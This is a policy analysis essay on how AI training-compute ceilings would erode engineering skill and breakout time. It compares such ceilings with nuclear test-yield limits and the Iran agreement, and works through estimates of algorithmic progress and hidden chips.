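Small models can reveal some kinds of instability before a large run begins. Reflection AI tested every proposed change on a series of models with 300 million to six billion active parameters, and accepted a change only if it saved compute across sizes without making training less stable. From time to time, the engineers combined many changes and trained the next larger model to see how the changes interacted.

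Engineers working under such a ceiling could work out some problems on paper. Each part of a transformer adds its output to a running total. If the outputs are independent and about equally large, the total grows with the square root of their number. Beam has 52 layers with two outputs each, so the final total would be about ten times as large as a single output. Beam's engineers kept the total steady by dividing by that square root. Someone who had never trained a large model could do the same calculation and test the remedy in a small one.

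However, Reflection AI found little useful information in models with fewer than 500 million active parameters. If the test models were trained on about 1,000 tokens per parameter, as Beam was, a model of that size would take 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP to train and the six-billion-parameter model would take 2.2 × 10^23. A ceiling of 10^23 would then rule out the largest test, and a ceiling of 10^21 would rule out every test the company considers useful. Lourie and colleagues got good results from much smaller models, but they tuned each one heavily and did not change the data, whereas Reflection AI was testing data and number formats as well as model designs.

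Some bugs have almost no visible effect in small models. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026), a practitioner's account, gives the example of a program that accidentally lets a model see a trace of the text it is supposed to predict. A small model may be unable to exploit the leak, so it trains normally, but a large one learns to use it and the run collapses for no obvious reason. An engineer who knows about this bug can check for it on one chip by changing a later word and seeing whether earlier predictions change. Written records could therefore preserve the test under any ceiling, but they would help less with a new kind of leak that nobody had yet encountered in a large model.

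### Which skills pass through small runs

Engineers would best retain their skills in forecasting loss, tuning, and comparing model designs. They can practise all three with 10^21 FLOP or less, and mistakes in these areas during a later frontier run would mostly waste compute. They would also stay skilled at splitting a model across chips under a FLOP ceiling if they still had the chips, but this skill would decline badly under a hardware ceiling.

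Engineers would lose the skill of managing long runs. Beam's learning rate rose gradually over the first 3,547 steps, less than 1% of its training. Those steps took about 2.5 × 10^22 FLOP, so under a ceiling of 10^22 Beam's engineers would have had to stop before the warm-up ended, and would never have seen the instability between experts that appeared late in the run. Engineers would also lose the skill of operating very large clusters, because 100,000 H100s would use up 10^23 FLOP in under an hour and 10^21 in 25 seconds. A team could practise starting such a cluster, but would hardly ever have to repair one during a run.

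How much engineers could practise post-training depends on whether they may use existing models. If they had to train their own, Marin's results suggest that they would have little to work with below about 10^21 FLOP. Models trained with so little compute score close to chance on standard tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming, even while the probabilities they give to correct answers improve. Reinforcement learning rewards successful attempts, so engineers would learn very little from applying it to a model that almost never succeeds.

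Even with a capable model, engineers under these ceilings could not practise reinforcement learning at its present scale. Reflection AI used 10,500 chips for four weeks to generate and learn from more than 100 million attempts at tasks, which is at least 1.7 times the chip time it spent on pretraining. Even if the chips did only a tenth as much useful work per hour as in pretraining, the reinforcement learning run would have used more than 5 × 10^23 FLOP, over five times the highest ceiling considered here.

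## The 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests as a precedent

No government has capped the size of AI training runs, but the United States and the Soviet Union did cap the size of their nuclear tests. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of July 1974 barred both countries from testing weapons underground with a yield above 150 kilotons, which is equivalent to 150,000 tons of TNT and about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. An earlier treaty had already banned their tests everywhere else. Both countries also promised to keep the number of tests to a minimum, but the treaty set no figure, and the United States continued to carry out about 20 a year. Its designers could therefore practise nearly as often as before, with smaller explosions.

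### Why 150 kilotons

Monitoring would have allowed a much lower limit. In early 1974 Secretary of State Henry Kissinger was preparing to discuss a test ban in Moscow. In *Nuclear Test Ban and Your Moscow Trip*, Jan Lodal of the National Security Council staff told him that distant seismic instruments could verify a ban at magnitude 4.5 with high confidence. That corresponds to 5 kilotons in hard rock and 50 in soft rock. In a second memo, *Threshold Test Ban and Your Moscow Trip*, Lodal and Sonnenfeldt also considered magnitude 5.75, or about 140 kilotons in hard rock. They warned that other countries would laugh at so high a limit unless the United States committed to lowering it. Yet they advised Kissinger to name either no figure or a very high one if he raised the subject at all, and called the idea "essentially a cosmetic agreement".

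Military agencies in both countries wanted to keep testing large weapons. In *DoD and AEC Position on Threshold Test Ban* (1974), the US Department of Defense and Atomic Energy Commission asked for a limit of magnitude 5.8, with five larger tests a year for a limited period. The Soviet negotiator Roland Timerbaev recalls in *On the "Threshold" Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76* (2007) that Soviet agencies hoped for one or two explosions above a megaton (1,000 kilotons) and three or four of 500 kilotons. An American official later told him that the US military had wanted 600 kilotons, and that Kissinger first agreed on 200 with the Soviet foreign minister, then had President Nixon propose 150. That story is second-hand, but the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* from the Moscow summit records that the Americans proposed 150 kilotons and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, accepted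 it as a big concession.

Both countries could accept the concession because, according to Timerbaev, they had essentially finished developing their highest-yield warheads. Edward Ifft, deputy head of the American delegation, adds in *The Threshold Test Ban Treaty* that large tests in Nevada were shaking buildings in Las Vegas. The limit still had some effect, since Ifft counts at least 24 Soviet tests and about a dozen American ones above 150 kilotons from 1972 to 1976. But the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), which had expected a limit of 15 kilotons at worst, did not think the needs of inspectors justified the higher figure. The limit was a political compromise that let the laboratories continue most of the work they still wanted to do.

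The two governments did not begin to observe the limit until 1976, which gave their laboratories time to prepare. Nixon ordered a programme to complete all essential tests above 100 kilotons by 1 January of that year (Kissinger, *National Security Decision Memorandum 256*, 1974). The Lawrence Livermore Laboratory, one of the two American laboratories that designed nuclear weapons, did four years' work on several high-yield weapons in two. If a compute ceiling were announced a year or two in advance, developers would probably hurry to finish their largest models in the same way, so their engineers would have recent experience of runs above the ceiling when it took effect.

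### Testing at reduced yield

A modern strategic warhead explodes in two stages. In the first, called the primary, conventional explosives compress a core of plutonium or uranium and start a fission explosion. Energy from the primary then ignites the secondary, which contains fusion fuel and supplies most of the yield of a large weapon. Under the 150-kiloton limit, designers could still test a primary at full yield with a smaller secondary. For a more powerful weapon, they could test a reduced-yield version and calculate how the full version would behave.

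Officials explained how far they trusted this method at 1977 hearings of the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations, published as *Threshold Test Ban and Peaceful Nuclear Explosion Treaties* (1977). Alfred Starbird, who oversaw the government's weapons programme, said that a new weapon usually had at least one test near full yield. The laboratories had put a few designs into service without one, but he thought they could do so with high confidence only after successful tests of similar designs. Roger Batzel, Livermore's director, expected extensive partial-yield tests to support some new warheads somewhat above 150 kilotons, though these would usually be heavier, less safe or less certain to work. Harold Agnew, director of Los Alamos, the other design laboratory, thought it imprudent to deploy a design that differed greatly from tested ones. For much higher yields, the military would have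 to reuse old warheads and accept heavier or less effective missiles.

Batzel also told the senators that the treaty "precludes invention" above the limit, because his staff would stop thinking about concepts they could not test. If he was right, people can lose a skill because they no longer expect to use it, even when they could still practise much of it. AI engineers under a permanent ceiling might likewise stop asking how a method would behave with 500 times as much compute, even though they could study the question with small runs and scaling laws.

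### The argument over one kiloton

In August 1986 the House of Representatives voted to stop funding tests above 1 kiloton if the Soviet Union stopped them too and cooperated on monitoring. The measure did not become law, but the House passed it again the next year, and senators proposed a version that allowed a few tests of up to 15 kilotons. In *A Low-Threshold Nuclear Test Ban*, von Hippel, Feiveson and Paine (1987) studied what weapon designers could still do under such limits. They had no access to secret designs and relied on public information and simple physics, but several reviewers assured them that the secret literature did not invalidate their basic conclusions.

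They found that the usefulness of a test depends largely on the temperatures it reaches. Modern primaries contain a little fusion fuel, which "boosts" the explosion by releasing extra neutrons just before the core flies apart. The fuel reacts fast enough only at about 100 million degrees, and a practical primary does not get that hot until its yield approaches 1 kiloton. At about 10 kilotons, the primary begins to produce X-rays efficiently enough to ignite a high-yield secondary. The American testing record fits this account, because a relatively large number of tests from 1980 to 1984 had yields of 5 to 15 kilotons.

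Von Hippel and colleagues argued that a 1-kiloton limit, with one test a year allowed at 5 to 15 kilotons, could satisfy those who worried about the reliability of existing weapons. From 1970 to 1985, only about one American test in 20 had served to assess or correct defects in the stockpile. Certifying even a modestly improved warhead took about ten tests, so a laboratory that used its whole quota on one new design would need about ten years. They also noted that tests below 1 kiloton would still let designers explore physics that could help them build larger weapons if the treaty collapsed. The physicist Richard Garwin therefore wanted to allow only releases of nuclear energy small enough to take place safely in an occupied building.

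Harold Brown, a former defence secretary and director of Livermore, endorsed a 5-kiloton limit in 1986. A year later he said he could support a few tests a year at 10 to 15 kilotons, and the rest at 1 to 2. This mix makes sense if a test's usefulness rises in steps as its yield increases. A 5-kiloton test is large enough for boosting but too small to test many primaries at full yield, so designers may learn little more from it than from a 2-kiloton test.

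### What the laboratories said about skill

In April 1977 Agnew and Batzel wrote to a congressman about what weapons designers could still do under different test limits. Agnew believed that tests of up to a few kilotons would preserve a design capability and allow improvements to battlefield weapons, but that tests below 5 or 10 kilotons could do little to improve strategic ones. Batzel thought that tests in the kiloton range, with an occasional one of tens of kilotons, would let Soviet scientists maintain "a variety of essential skills" but not design new strategic weapons.

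Both directors expected a complete ban to destroy the American design capability within a few years. Batzel argued that the best people would leave and that the rest could not keep learning without experiments. He wrote that such practitioners "eventually become unable to recognize that they are becoming incompetent". Both men thought that a steady programme of tests much smaller than 150 kilotons could preserve most of the underlying skill, although new large weapons would require large tests.

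The directors had an interest in the outcome, since Lodal had reported in 1974 that the Atomic Energy Commission opposed a complete ban partly to keep its laboratories viable. Norris Bradbury, a former director of Los Alamos, wrote to President Carter with Garwin and another former weapon designer, Carson Mark, to challenge the laboratories' concerns about reliability. Ray Kidder, also a former designer, later reviewed several publicly discussed weapon defects and concluded that none showed that explosive tests were needed to maintain confidence in thoroughly tested weapons. Jack Rosengren, who had presented those cases as evidence for testing, wrote a rebuttal, and Kidder answered it.

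These critics mostly argued about whether old weapons would still work. A weapon can remain reliable after the people who could design a new one have gone, so Kidder could be right about the stockpile even if Batzel was right about designers. Similarly, AI companies could keep serving old models under a training-compute limit without employing anyone who could train a larger one.

### What the JASON panel expected at each yield

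The United States conducted its last nuclear test in 1992 and then joined negotiations on a complete ban. Officials had to decide whether the ban should permit very small explosions. JASON, a group of scientists that advises the government, considered the question in Drell, Cornwall and colleagues (1995), *Nuclear Testing*. Its 14-member panel included Garwin and had access to classified evidence.

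| Yield of a test | What the panel thought it could show | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 4 pounds of TNT | At best, that an accidental detonation at one point would not cause a nuclear explosion | Designers must drastically alter the primary |
| Up to 100 tons | Some of the fission process before boosting | Partial and possibly misleading as a guide to performance |
| Up to about 500 tons | Ignition and early burning of the boost fuel | Designers must extrapolate to the primary's full yield |
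| Above about 10,000 tons | The primary at full yield and ignition of the secondary | The panel expected no problem serious enough to require this |

If a primary's full yield is 10 kilotons, a 500-ton test requires a twentyfold extrapolation. The panel accepted that this could give some confidence because boosting, the critical process, has begun at 500 tons. Boosting has not begun at 100 tons, so a successful test at that yield may be little evidence that the weapon will work. A small trial predicts a large one well only if the important processes happen in both. Reflection AI similarly found little useful information in language models with fewer than 500 million active parameters.

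Drell and colleagues also found that 500-ton tests would have to continue indefinitely to support long-term confidence in the weapons. Factories would later replace ageing parts using different processes, and designers would need to test the rebuilt weapons. A few years of tests would improve theory and computer models but would not check those later changes. Permitting the tests indefinitely would turn the complete ban into another threshold treaty, and the panel did not think their benefit was important enough to prioritize them over other ways of maintaining the stockpile.

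The panel concluded that the United States could accept a permanent ban, provided it could withdraw if an unexpected problem threatened its supreme national interests. On 11 August 1995, about a week after the report was released, President Clinton announced that the United States would seek a ban on nuclear explosions of any yield.

The panel was more optimistic about skill than Agnew and Batzel had been. It expected a well-funded programme of experiments and calculations without nuclear explosions to attract and retain experienced scientists, although it admitted that the field had lost some of its glamour. But it assumed that the United States would develop no new weapon designs. Scientists who only had to understand and maintain existing weapons needed a narrower set of skills than the designers Batzel was worried about. The panel was also making a forecast, since the country had gone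 without tests for only three years.

### Steps and slopes

Designers could still have tested most primaries at full yield if the limit had been lowered from 150 kilotons to 15. But lowering it from 1 kiloton to 100 tons would have stopped them from studying boosting at all. Both are tenfold reductions, so they would be equal on a measure like the gap, which counts factors of ten.

For some purposes, usefulness fell gradually rather than in steps as the limit was lowered. The largest weapon that designers could test in full shrank in direct proportion to the limit, and extrapolating to larger weapons became steadily riskier. The steps were also somewhat blurred. Boost fuel starts to burn at around 500 tons, but Theodore Taylor, a former designer whom von Hippel and colleagues quote, found it hard to imagine a militarily attractive boosted weapon below about a kiloton.

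Reinforcement learning is the closest equivalent to boosting in AI training, because it needs a model that sometimes succeeds. Marin's results suggest that models trained with less than about 10^21 FLOP rarely do. Splitting a model across chips also has a clear starting point, but that point depends on the model's size rather than total FLOP.

Problems with very large clusters usually grow more gradually. Meta expects lost time to rise sharply between 32,000 and 100,000 GPUs, but this is not a fixed threshold, because the rise depends on how often chips fail and how quickly the job restarts, both of which engineers can change. Rare software bugs also become more frequent as the number of chips rises, with no clear starting point.

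The public evidence therefore gives little reason to expect a sharp loss of skill at any particular ceiling between 10^24 and 10^27 FLOP. The clearest thresholds seem to lie below that range, where models become too weak for some kinds of post-training. Other thresholds may exist at the frontier that companies have not disclosed.

A FLOP ceiling also differs from a yield limit in that it restricts total computation, so engineers can still work on a very large cluster for a few hours even when the ceiling is low. A nuclear designer under a 1-kiloton limit has no similar way to reach the conditions of a 10-kiloton explosion. A cap on the number of connected chips would be a closer equivalent to a yield limit, because it would prevent engineers from working on a large cluster even briefly.

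### Where the comparison breaks down

Secrecy makes the nuclear evidence hard to check. Von Hippel and colleagues said that outsiders could not settle the dispute over reliability from the fragments the laboratories had declassified, and part of the JASON panel's reasoning is classified. AI companies also keep many methods secret, but Meta, ByteDance and DeepSeek have described large training systems in detail. An engineer who had never worked on such a system could at least study how others built one.

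AI engineers also get far more trials. The JASON panel drew on just over 1,000 American nuclear tests in 50 years. About 150 of these, from the previous two decades, involved modern weapon types. ByteDance's platform ran 778,135 jobs in three months. Researchers can train dozens of small models to see how a problem changes with size, and even runs of 10^24 FLOP are cheap enough to repeat, whereas nuclear designers often had only a few tests of a given design. This makes it easier to extrapolate in AI, at least for things that small runs can measure.

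Boosting required about as large an explosion in 1995 as in 1987, because the underlying physics had not changed. Warhead design was also improving slowly by 1974, when Lodal called past and expected gains in yield for a given weight relatively small. In AI, however, better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given ability, and new chips change how often clusters fail. A ceiling set just above a useful step could be far above it a few years later. The treaty also stopped explosions of a size both countries had largely finished using, while a compute ceiling would interrupt a practice that is still growing.

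The economics also differ. Governments paid weapons laboratories to keep experts available whether or not another test was planned. Agnew told the Senate that weapons made up less than half of Los Alamos's work, and that only a fifth to a third of that weapons work was directly connected to specific tests. He thought much of the rest could continue under a complete ban and help retain staff for some years. An AI company has no duty to preserve skills it cannot use, though it might employ the same engineers to run services for customers.

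Nuclear explosives did have some civilian uses, which worried the laboratory directors. The Soviet Union carried out 124 "peaceful" explosions for purposes such as creating underground gas stores and digging canals. Batzel warned that designing explosives for such projects required all the skills needed for nuclear weapons, so a country could stay in practice through civilian work. In 1976 the two governments signed a second treaty that limited each individual peaceful explosion to the same 150 kilotons. Commercial AI training could preserve skills in the same way, and on a much larger scale, because companies would have their own reasons to pay for runs up to the limit.

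## Setting the limit by breakout time

Negotiators arrived at the 150-kiloton limit by bargaining over a single number, and the laboratories then worked out what they could still do under it. Negotiators can instead decide how much warning they want if a party starts to cheat, then choose limits that would provide it. A September 2026 proposal would do this for AI, using the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran as its model. Its author hurried to publish it before a planned meeting between Presidents Trump and Xi.

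### One year for Iran

A uranium bomb works best with about 90% uranium-235, an isotope that makes up only 0.7% of natural uranium. Iran uses centrifuges to enrich uranium, which means raising that share. Before the agreement, American officials thought Iran needed two to three months to produce enough material for one bomb. The White House's *Parameters for a Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2015) lists the limits meant to extend this time to at least a year, for at least ten years. Iran would cut its installed centrifuges from about 19,000 to 6,104, all of the oldest type, and use only 5,060 of them to enrich uranium. It would enrich uranium to no more than 3.67% and cut its stockpile of enriched uranium from 10,000 kilograms to 300.

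Figures in the physicist John Holdren's *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs* (2026) allow a rough check of the one-year margin. He measures enrichment effort in separative work units (SWU). Making a kilogram of 93% enriched uranium from natural uranium takes 202 SWU, an efficient bomb needs about 25 kilograms, and one of Iran's oldest centrifuges provides 0.8 to 1 SWU a year.

25 kg × 202 SWU per kg = 5,050 SWU

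5,060 centrifuges × 1 SWU a year = 5,060 SWU a year

Iran would therefore have needed about a year. Slower centrifuges would have lengthened this, and starting from the permitted stockpile would have shortened it.

The one-year breakout estimate covered only the time to gather the material for a weapon, not the time to build one, as Arms Control Association's *Appendix D* explains. US intelligence agencies thought Iran more likely to use secret sites than declared ones, but the estimate left secret sites out, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026). A State Department official told the service that breakout was "a useful metric to help quantify" what the United States wanted from the talks.

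The United States left the agreement in 2018, and Iran began exceeding the limits in 2019. By March 2022 Iran's breakout time was as little as one week. The agreement's official termination date was 18 October 2025, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). The September proposal attributes the collapse to politics rather than to the idea of a time margin.

Iran also provides rare evidence about skill. American officials thought that if Iran had returned to the original limits, its breakout time would have been less than the earlier one year, because its engineers had gained experience with better centrifuges. Eric Brewer, a former intelligence official whom the Congressional Research Service cites, thought that without this experience Iran would probably have used less efficient machines for a breakout. An AI agreement that lowered its compute limit after a few years would have the same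 problem, because engineers would remember for at least a while what they had learned from larger runs.

### Two to three years for AI

The September proposal would cap AI capabilities at a level from which a skilled, well-funded team would need two to three years to reach dangerous ones, such as the ability to self-improve without human help or to help people create deadly viruses. The author wants a longer margin than Iran's because AI progress is harder to predict. Governments would still have time to respond if an estimate of three years turned out to be one, even though many institutions hold their top-level meetings only once a year. They might not have time if an estimate of one year turned out to be four months.

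The target would be hard to meet. The author believes developers are one to two years from fully self-improving AI, and so suggests destroying the weights of at least GPT-6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5.1. But nobody could recall the models people have already downloaded, and the author puts those six to eight months behind the best closed models. If everyone restarted from the downloaded models and progressed at the recent pace, they would need 1.5 to 2.7 years to reach fully self-improving AI. That range only partly overlaps the target, so limits on chips would have to add the remaining time.

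The author treats chips and permitted capability as partly interchangeable. An agreement that allowed GPT-6 and a certain number of chips might give the same breakout time as one that allowed the weaker Fable 5.0 and twice as many chips. The authority could also adjust the limits. It might order companies to destroy their best permitted model and return to the previous one if someone leaked a more efficient training method, or reduce the number of chips each party could hold if someone published a forbidden model's weights.

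The proposal gives no FLOP ceiling, and deriving one would require knowing how much training compute a self-improving AI takes. Nobody knows that figure, although physicists can calculate how much enrichment work a bomb's uranium takes. The proposal also measures breakout time for a skilled team, so it assumes that violators have lost no skill. This is a sensible precaution for an inspector, because overestimating the loss would leave less warning than planned. Any skill lost under a low ceiling would add to the warning time, but the parties could not rely on it.

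### Why the last stretch might be faster

The author expects the step from 80% to 100% of the way to dangerous capabilities to take less time than the step from 60% to 80%, because better models help researchers build the next ones. For illustration, suppose there are five equal steps, the first takes six months, and each later step takes 20% less time than the last. All five take about 20 months. After four steps, a fifth of the distance remains, but covering it takes only about 2.5 months, an eighth of the total time. Raising the permitted level would therefore reduce the remaining time by a larger percentage than the remaining distance.

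The proposal contrasts this with uranium, where each additional pound takes the same work. That is true of quantity, but each additional percentage point of enrichment takes less work than the last. Holdren calculates that uranium enriched to 5%, the level used in many power stations, has already had 71% of the work needed to reach 93%, and uranium enriched to 60% has had 97%. The Iran agreement therefore had to cap the enrichment level as well as the amount.

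The share of training compute done in advance is closer to proportional to the limit. A team that stopped a run at 10^26 FLOP and later continued it to 5 × 10^26 would have done 20% of the computation beforehand, compared with 0.2% under a limit of 10^24. Any acceleration near the limit has to come from elsewhere, mainly from AI's contribution to research. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reports that this contribution could create a runaway loop, and that some experts think superintelligence could arrive as soon as 2027. If those experts are right, small differences in the limit could matter a great deal, whatever happens to engineers' skills.

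### Catching up or resuming the old pace

In *Cruxes for overhang* (2023), Zach Stein-Perlman of the research group AI Impacts wrote that a training run of 10^28 FLOP would go better if the developer had done one of 10^27 FLOP a year earlier, though he did not know how much better. He was discussing the "overhang" that a compute limit might create, which is how far developers could quickly scale up if they were allowed to.

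He describes two simplified models of what happens after a limit ends. In the first, developers immediately catch up to where they would have been without it. In the second, they resume growth at the old pace, so a two-year limit delays them by two years. Suppose training runs had been growing fivefold a year before a limit held them at 10^27 FLOP for two years. In the first model, the first run after the limit ends could use 2.5 × 10^28 FLOP. In the second, developers would need two more years to reach that size.

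The argument that developers could catch up rests on what could still improve while large training runs are illegal. Companies might keep buying chips to serve customers, and manufacturers might keep making faster chips. Researchers could still test algorithms in small runs. A determined government could also concentrate resources. *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) estimates that a national project could bring compute growth forward by about two years. xAI, for example, moved quickly to an untried scale when it increased training compute fifteenfold in six months, from Grok-2 to Grok-3.

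The first argument that AI progress would resume at its old pace after a pause is that people learn by doing. Stein-Perlman adds that progress supports itself by bringing in revenue, investment, researchers and useful data, and by providing tools that speed up research, all of which a pause would weaken. He thinks the truth lies somewhere between his two models, but doesn't know where.

There is little historical evidence for the catch-up model. Jeffrey Heninger examined several hundred graphs of technological progress for AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023) and found no good example of an outside event stopping progress and rapid growth later restoring the old trend. The closest was the land speed record, which stalled in 1939 when industry turned to war production. Significant progress resumed only in 1963, when a jet-powered car first broke the record,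 using technology developed for aircraft in the meantime. Speeds then rose rapidly for two years but did not quite reach the old trend. The US navy between the world wars came up in the LessWrong discussion of Heninger's post as another possible partial case, but the other great powers' navies showed no such pattern.

Heninger concludes that AI progress would more likely resume at a similar or slower rate after a ban, and he suggests several reasons. Governments often extend temporary bans or replace them with other rules. Investors and skilled workers leave, and the workers would take longer to return than the money. AI also accounts for much of the demand for advanced chips, so a ban would probably slow chip development.

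Both posts are mainly about what happens after a ban ends, which differs from a breakout. A government that secretly broke an agreement would gain no customers and could not recruit openly. But it would only need enough chips and perhaps a few hundred capable people for one project, rather than a revived industry, and it could prepare for years and choose when to start.

### A worked example

Suppose the forbidden capability requires a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, about the size of the largest known run. The violator can gather chips and retrain its engineers at the same time, much as US estimates assumed that Iran could enrich uranium while preparing the rest of the bomb. Breakout time is then:

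the longer of (time to gather chips, time to regain skill) + time to run the training

On 100,000 H100s at 40% utilization, the run takes 145 days, or 4.8 months.

Nobody has measured how long it takes to regain skill, so the example assumes five months for each order of magnitude between the ceiling and the forbidden run. This is close to xAI's pace between Grok-2 and Grok-3, although xAI's six months included the training itself and its engineers were not out of practice. At that rate, regaining skill takes 3.5 months from a ceiling of 10^26 FLOP, a gap of 0.7 orders of magnitude, and 13.5 months from a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP, a gap of 2.7.

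For the chips, Finke (2026) reports in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that the fastest planned construction of a gigawatt-scale data centre takes 12 months, and that the fastest completed build of a frontier data centre took about four months. The table compares a violator that already has the chips with one that needs 12 months to get them and one that needs three years because of strict controls.

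| Time to gather chips | Breakout time, ceiling of 10^26 | Breakout time, ceiling of 10^24 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 8.3 months | 18.3 months | 10 months |
| 12 months | 16.8 months | 18.3 months | 1.5 months |
| 36 months | 40.8 months | 40.8 months | none |

The height of the ceiling matters only if regaining skill from the lower ceiling takes longer than gathering the chips. If engineers needed one month for each tenfold increase in compute, the lower ceiling would add two months in the first row, where the chips are already in place, and nothing in the other rows. If they needed 12 months, it would add 24 months in the first row, about 20 in the second, and nothing in the third. OpenAI took about two years for its tenfold step to GPT-4.5, so 12 months is not an extreme assumption.

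Under the five-month assumption, neither ceiling provides the proposal's two-to-three-year margin unless chips are also hard to get. A FLOP ceiling alone might leave breakout time in the first row, because companies could keep very large clusters to serve customers, and their government could take one over. The inspections and possible limits on chip connections in MIRI's draft would make this harder.

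Hidden chips are another route to breakout. *Is a pause enforceable?* (2026) estimates that inspectors would struggle to detect clusters smaller than about 10,000 H100-equivalents, or perhaps somewhat larger ones if the owner actively concealed them. The run in the example would take about four years on 10,000 H100s, so the training time alone would exceed the proposal's target.

But a government might hide far more than that. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes an international deal to delay superintelligence until 2040. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the project estimates that the parties could trace 98.5% of existing chips. For every ten million H100-equivalents in the world, the untraced 1.5% would be 150,000, enough to complete the example run in 96 days.

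In one branch of that scenario, a secret Chinese project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents and still needs more than ten years to reach superintelligence. At 40% utilization, those chips could perform 5 × 10^26 FLOP in about a month. The times differ because the secret project has to do years of research with a tiny share of the world's chips, while the violator in the worked example only needs to complete one run of known size. If the forbidden capability requires new discoveries, computing power for experiments could matter more than the size of the largest run or the engineers' experience with large clusters.

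### Falling compute needs

A fixed limit permits more capable models each year, because the training compute needed for a given capability keeps falling. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes this as a gain in compute efficiency. If a new method reaches the same capability with a third of the training compute, the gain is threefold.

Estimates of the rate vary widely. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, revised in February 2026, collects some of the lower ones. Epoch AI found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold fall per year, and Dario Amodei guessed fourfold in 2025. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimated about threefold, but for the compute needed to run models rather than train them. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives much higher estimates, with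 a weighted average of about 60-fold and a median of about 16-fold.

If a capability takes 5 × 10^26 FLOP today, these rates give the time until a developer could reach it legally.

| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Time until 10^26 FLOP is enough | Time until 10^24 FLOP is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 2.8-fold | 19 months | 6 years |
| Amodei | 4-fold | 14 months | 4.5 years |
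| MIRI, median | 16-fold | 7 months | 2.2 years |
| MIRI, weighted average | 60-fold | 5 months | 1.5 years |

MIRI's figures may be too high for this purpose. They come from the models that reached or exceeded each level of capability with the least training compute, and such models can often learn from the outputs of stronger ones. A violator trying to reach a new capability would have no stronger model to learn from. An agreement that restricted research would also slow the fall in compute needs. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* discusses whether the most important improvements depend on scale. If they do, as Gundlach and colleagues found for the change from LSTMs to transformers, compute needs would fall more slowly for developers who could do only small runs.

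Even the fourfold rate changes the worked example quickly. After a year, the forbidden run needs only 1.25 × 10^26 FLOP and takes 36 days on the same cluster. If the chips are already in place, breakout time falls from 8.3 months to 1.7 months under a ceiling of 10^26, and from 18.3 months to 11.7 months under a ceiling of 10^24. About two months later, the run becomes legal under the higher ceiling.

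As this happens, scale-dependent skill matters less for a breakout. If a few weeks of training were enough, engineers who had forgotten how to keep 100,000 chips working for five months would not need to relearn it. The authority could preserve the gap by lowering the ceiling as fast as compute needs fell, but at the fourfold rate a ceiling of 10^26 would drop below 10^24 in just over three years. Restricting chips would preserve the gap with less effect on the size of legal runs.

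### Know-how in models, code and records

The worked example also assumes that skill exists only in people. AI systems now do much of the engineering at leading companies, and a company could store them along with its training code, failure logs and internal documents. Five years later, a new team could ask a stored model to explain the code and suggest causes for a fault. Some of the skill is already built into ordinary software, such as Meta's system for removing faulty servers.

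This would weaken the link between the ceiling and the loss of skill. The knowledge in a stored model depends on what its developer had done before the agreement, not on which runs are legal afterwards. MIRI's draft lets people keep using existing models, so companies could have the same stored knowledge under its ceiling of 10^24 FLOP as under one of 10^26. If that knowledge cut the time to regain skill from five months to one month per factor of ten, the gap between the two ceilings in the first row of the example would shrink from ten months to two.

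Policy researchers already treat models as important contributors to AI research. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) suggest limiting which models companies may use to automate this research. Their best guess is to allow only models that finished training at least nine months earlier, though the permitted capability might rise over time. This would slow the feedback from each new model to the next. It would do little to erase the know-how stored in existing models, because a model from before the agreement would soon be old enough to use.

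There is also recent evidence that the models cannot yet replace experienced staff. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its own work. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task, although two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to identify the key findings.

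These were mostly research and analysis tasks, so they are only indirect evidence about running a large cluster. Still, a habit of relying on first attempts would be a serious weakness in a run like GPT-4.5's, where the worst bug had the cause the team thought least likely. But an AI system could test dozens of unlikely causes while people slept. There seems to be no public test in which AI systems restart frontier-scale training without experienced engineers.

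Stored knowledge would also become outdated. A model from 2026 would have no information about the faults of chips made in 2031, so the model and the engineers would have to learn about them from practice.

The September proposal would destroy some of this stored know-how, perhaps unintentionally, because a company that deleted its best models would lose the most capable AI help it had for rebuilding them. Its code and logs would survive unless the agreement covered them too. The downloadable models, which are less than a year behind the best ones, would also survive.

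### Raising a ceiling in steps

If a ceiling ended suddenly, engineers would have to cross the whole gap in scale at once. Stein-Perlman suggests that governments think early about what will follow a ceiling, and possibly raise it gradually. If the ceiling rose from 10^26 to 10^27 and later to 10^28 FLOP, developers would get the intermediate practice he thinks would help.

Finke examines this idea in more detail, assuming a training limit like MIRI's. The parties would raise the limit each time they met a "relaxation condition", and a high enough limit would in effect end the agreement. He compares possible conditions by how accurately they track the risk, how easily the parties could verify them, how much freedom they leave governments, and whether earlier treaties provide a precedent. None of the treaties he surveyed, including the main nuclear arms agreements and the Paris climate agreement,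 set criteria for ending the whole treaty.

A fixed expiry date would be easy to verify but would be little evidence that AI had become safe. Finke also notes that developers confident that a limit would expire could use the time before that date to prepare to expand. They might gather chips and rehearse, so breakout time would be shortest just before the limit rose. The same preparation would make the first larger runs more likely to succeed.

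He recommends an initial period of five years, in which a new organisation would work out conditions covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe harm to society. If the parties could not agree on the conditions by then, they could extend the agreement for two years or end it. He points out that progress would continue in the meantime. At Amodei's fourfold rate, a capability that takes 5 × 10^26 FLOP today would take about 5 × 10^23 after five years, which is below a ceiling of 10^24. At Epoch AI's slower rate, it would take about 2.8 × 10^24, and the first tenfold increase in the ceiling would make it legal.

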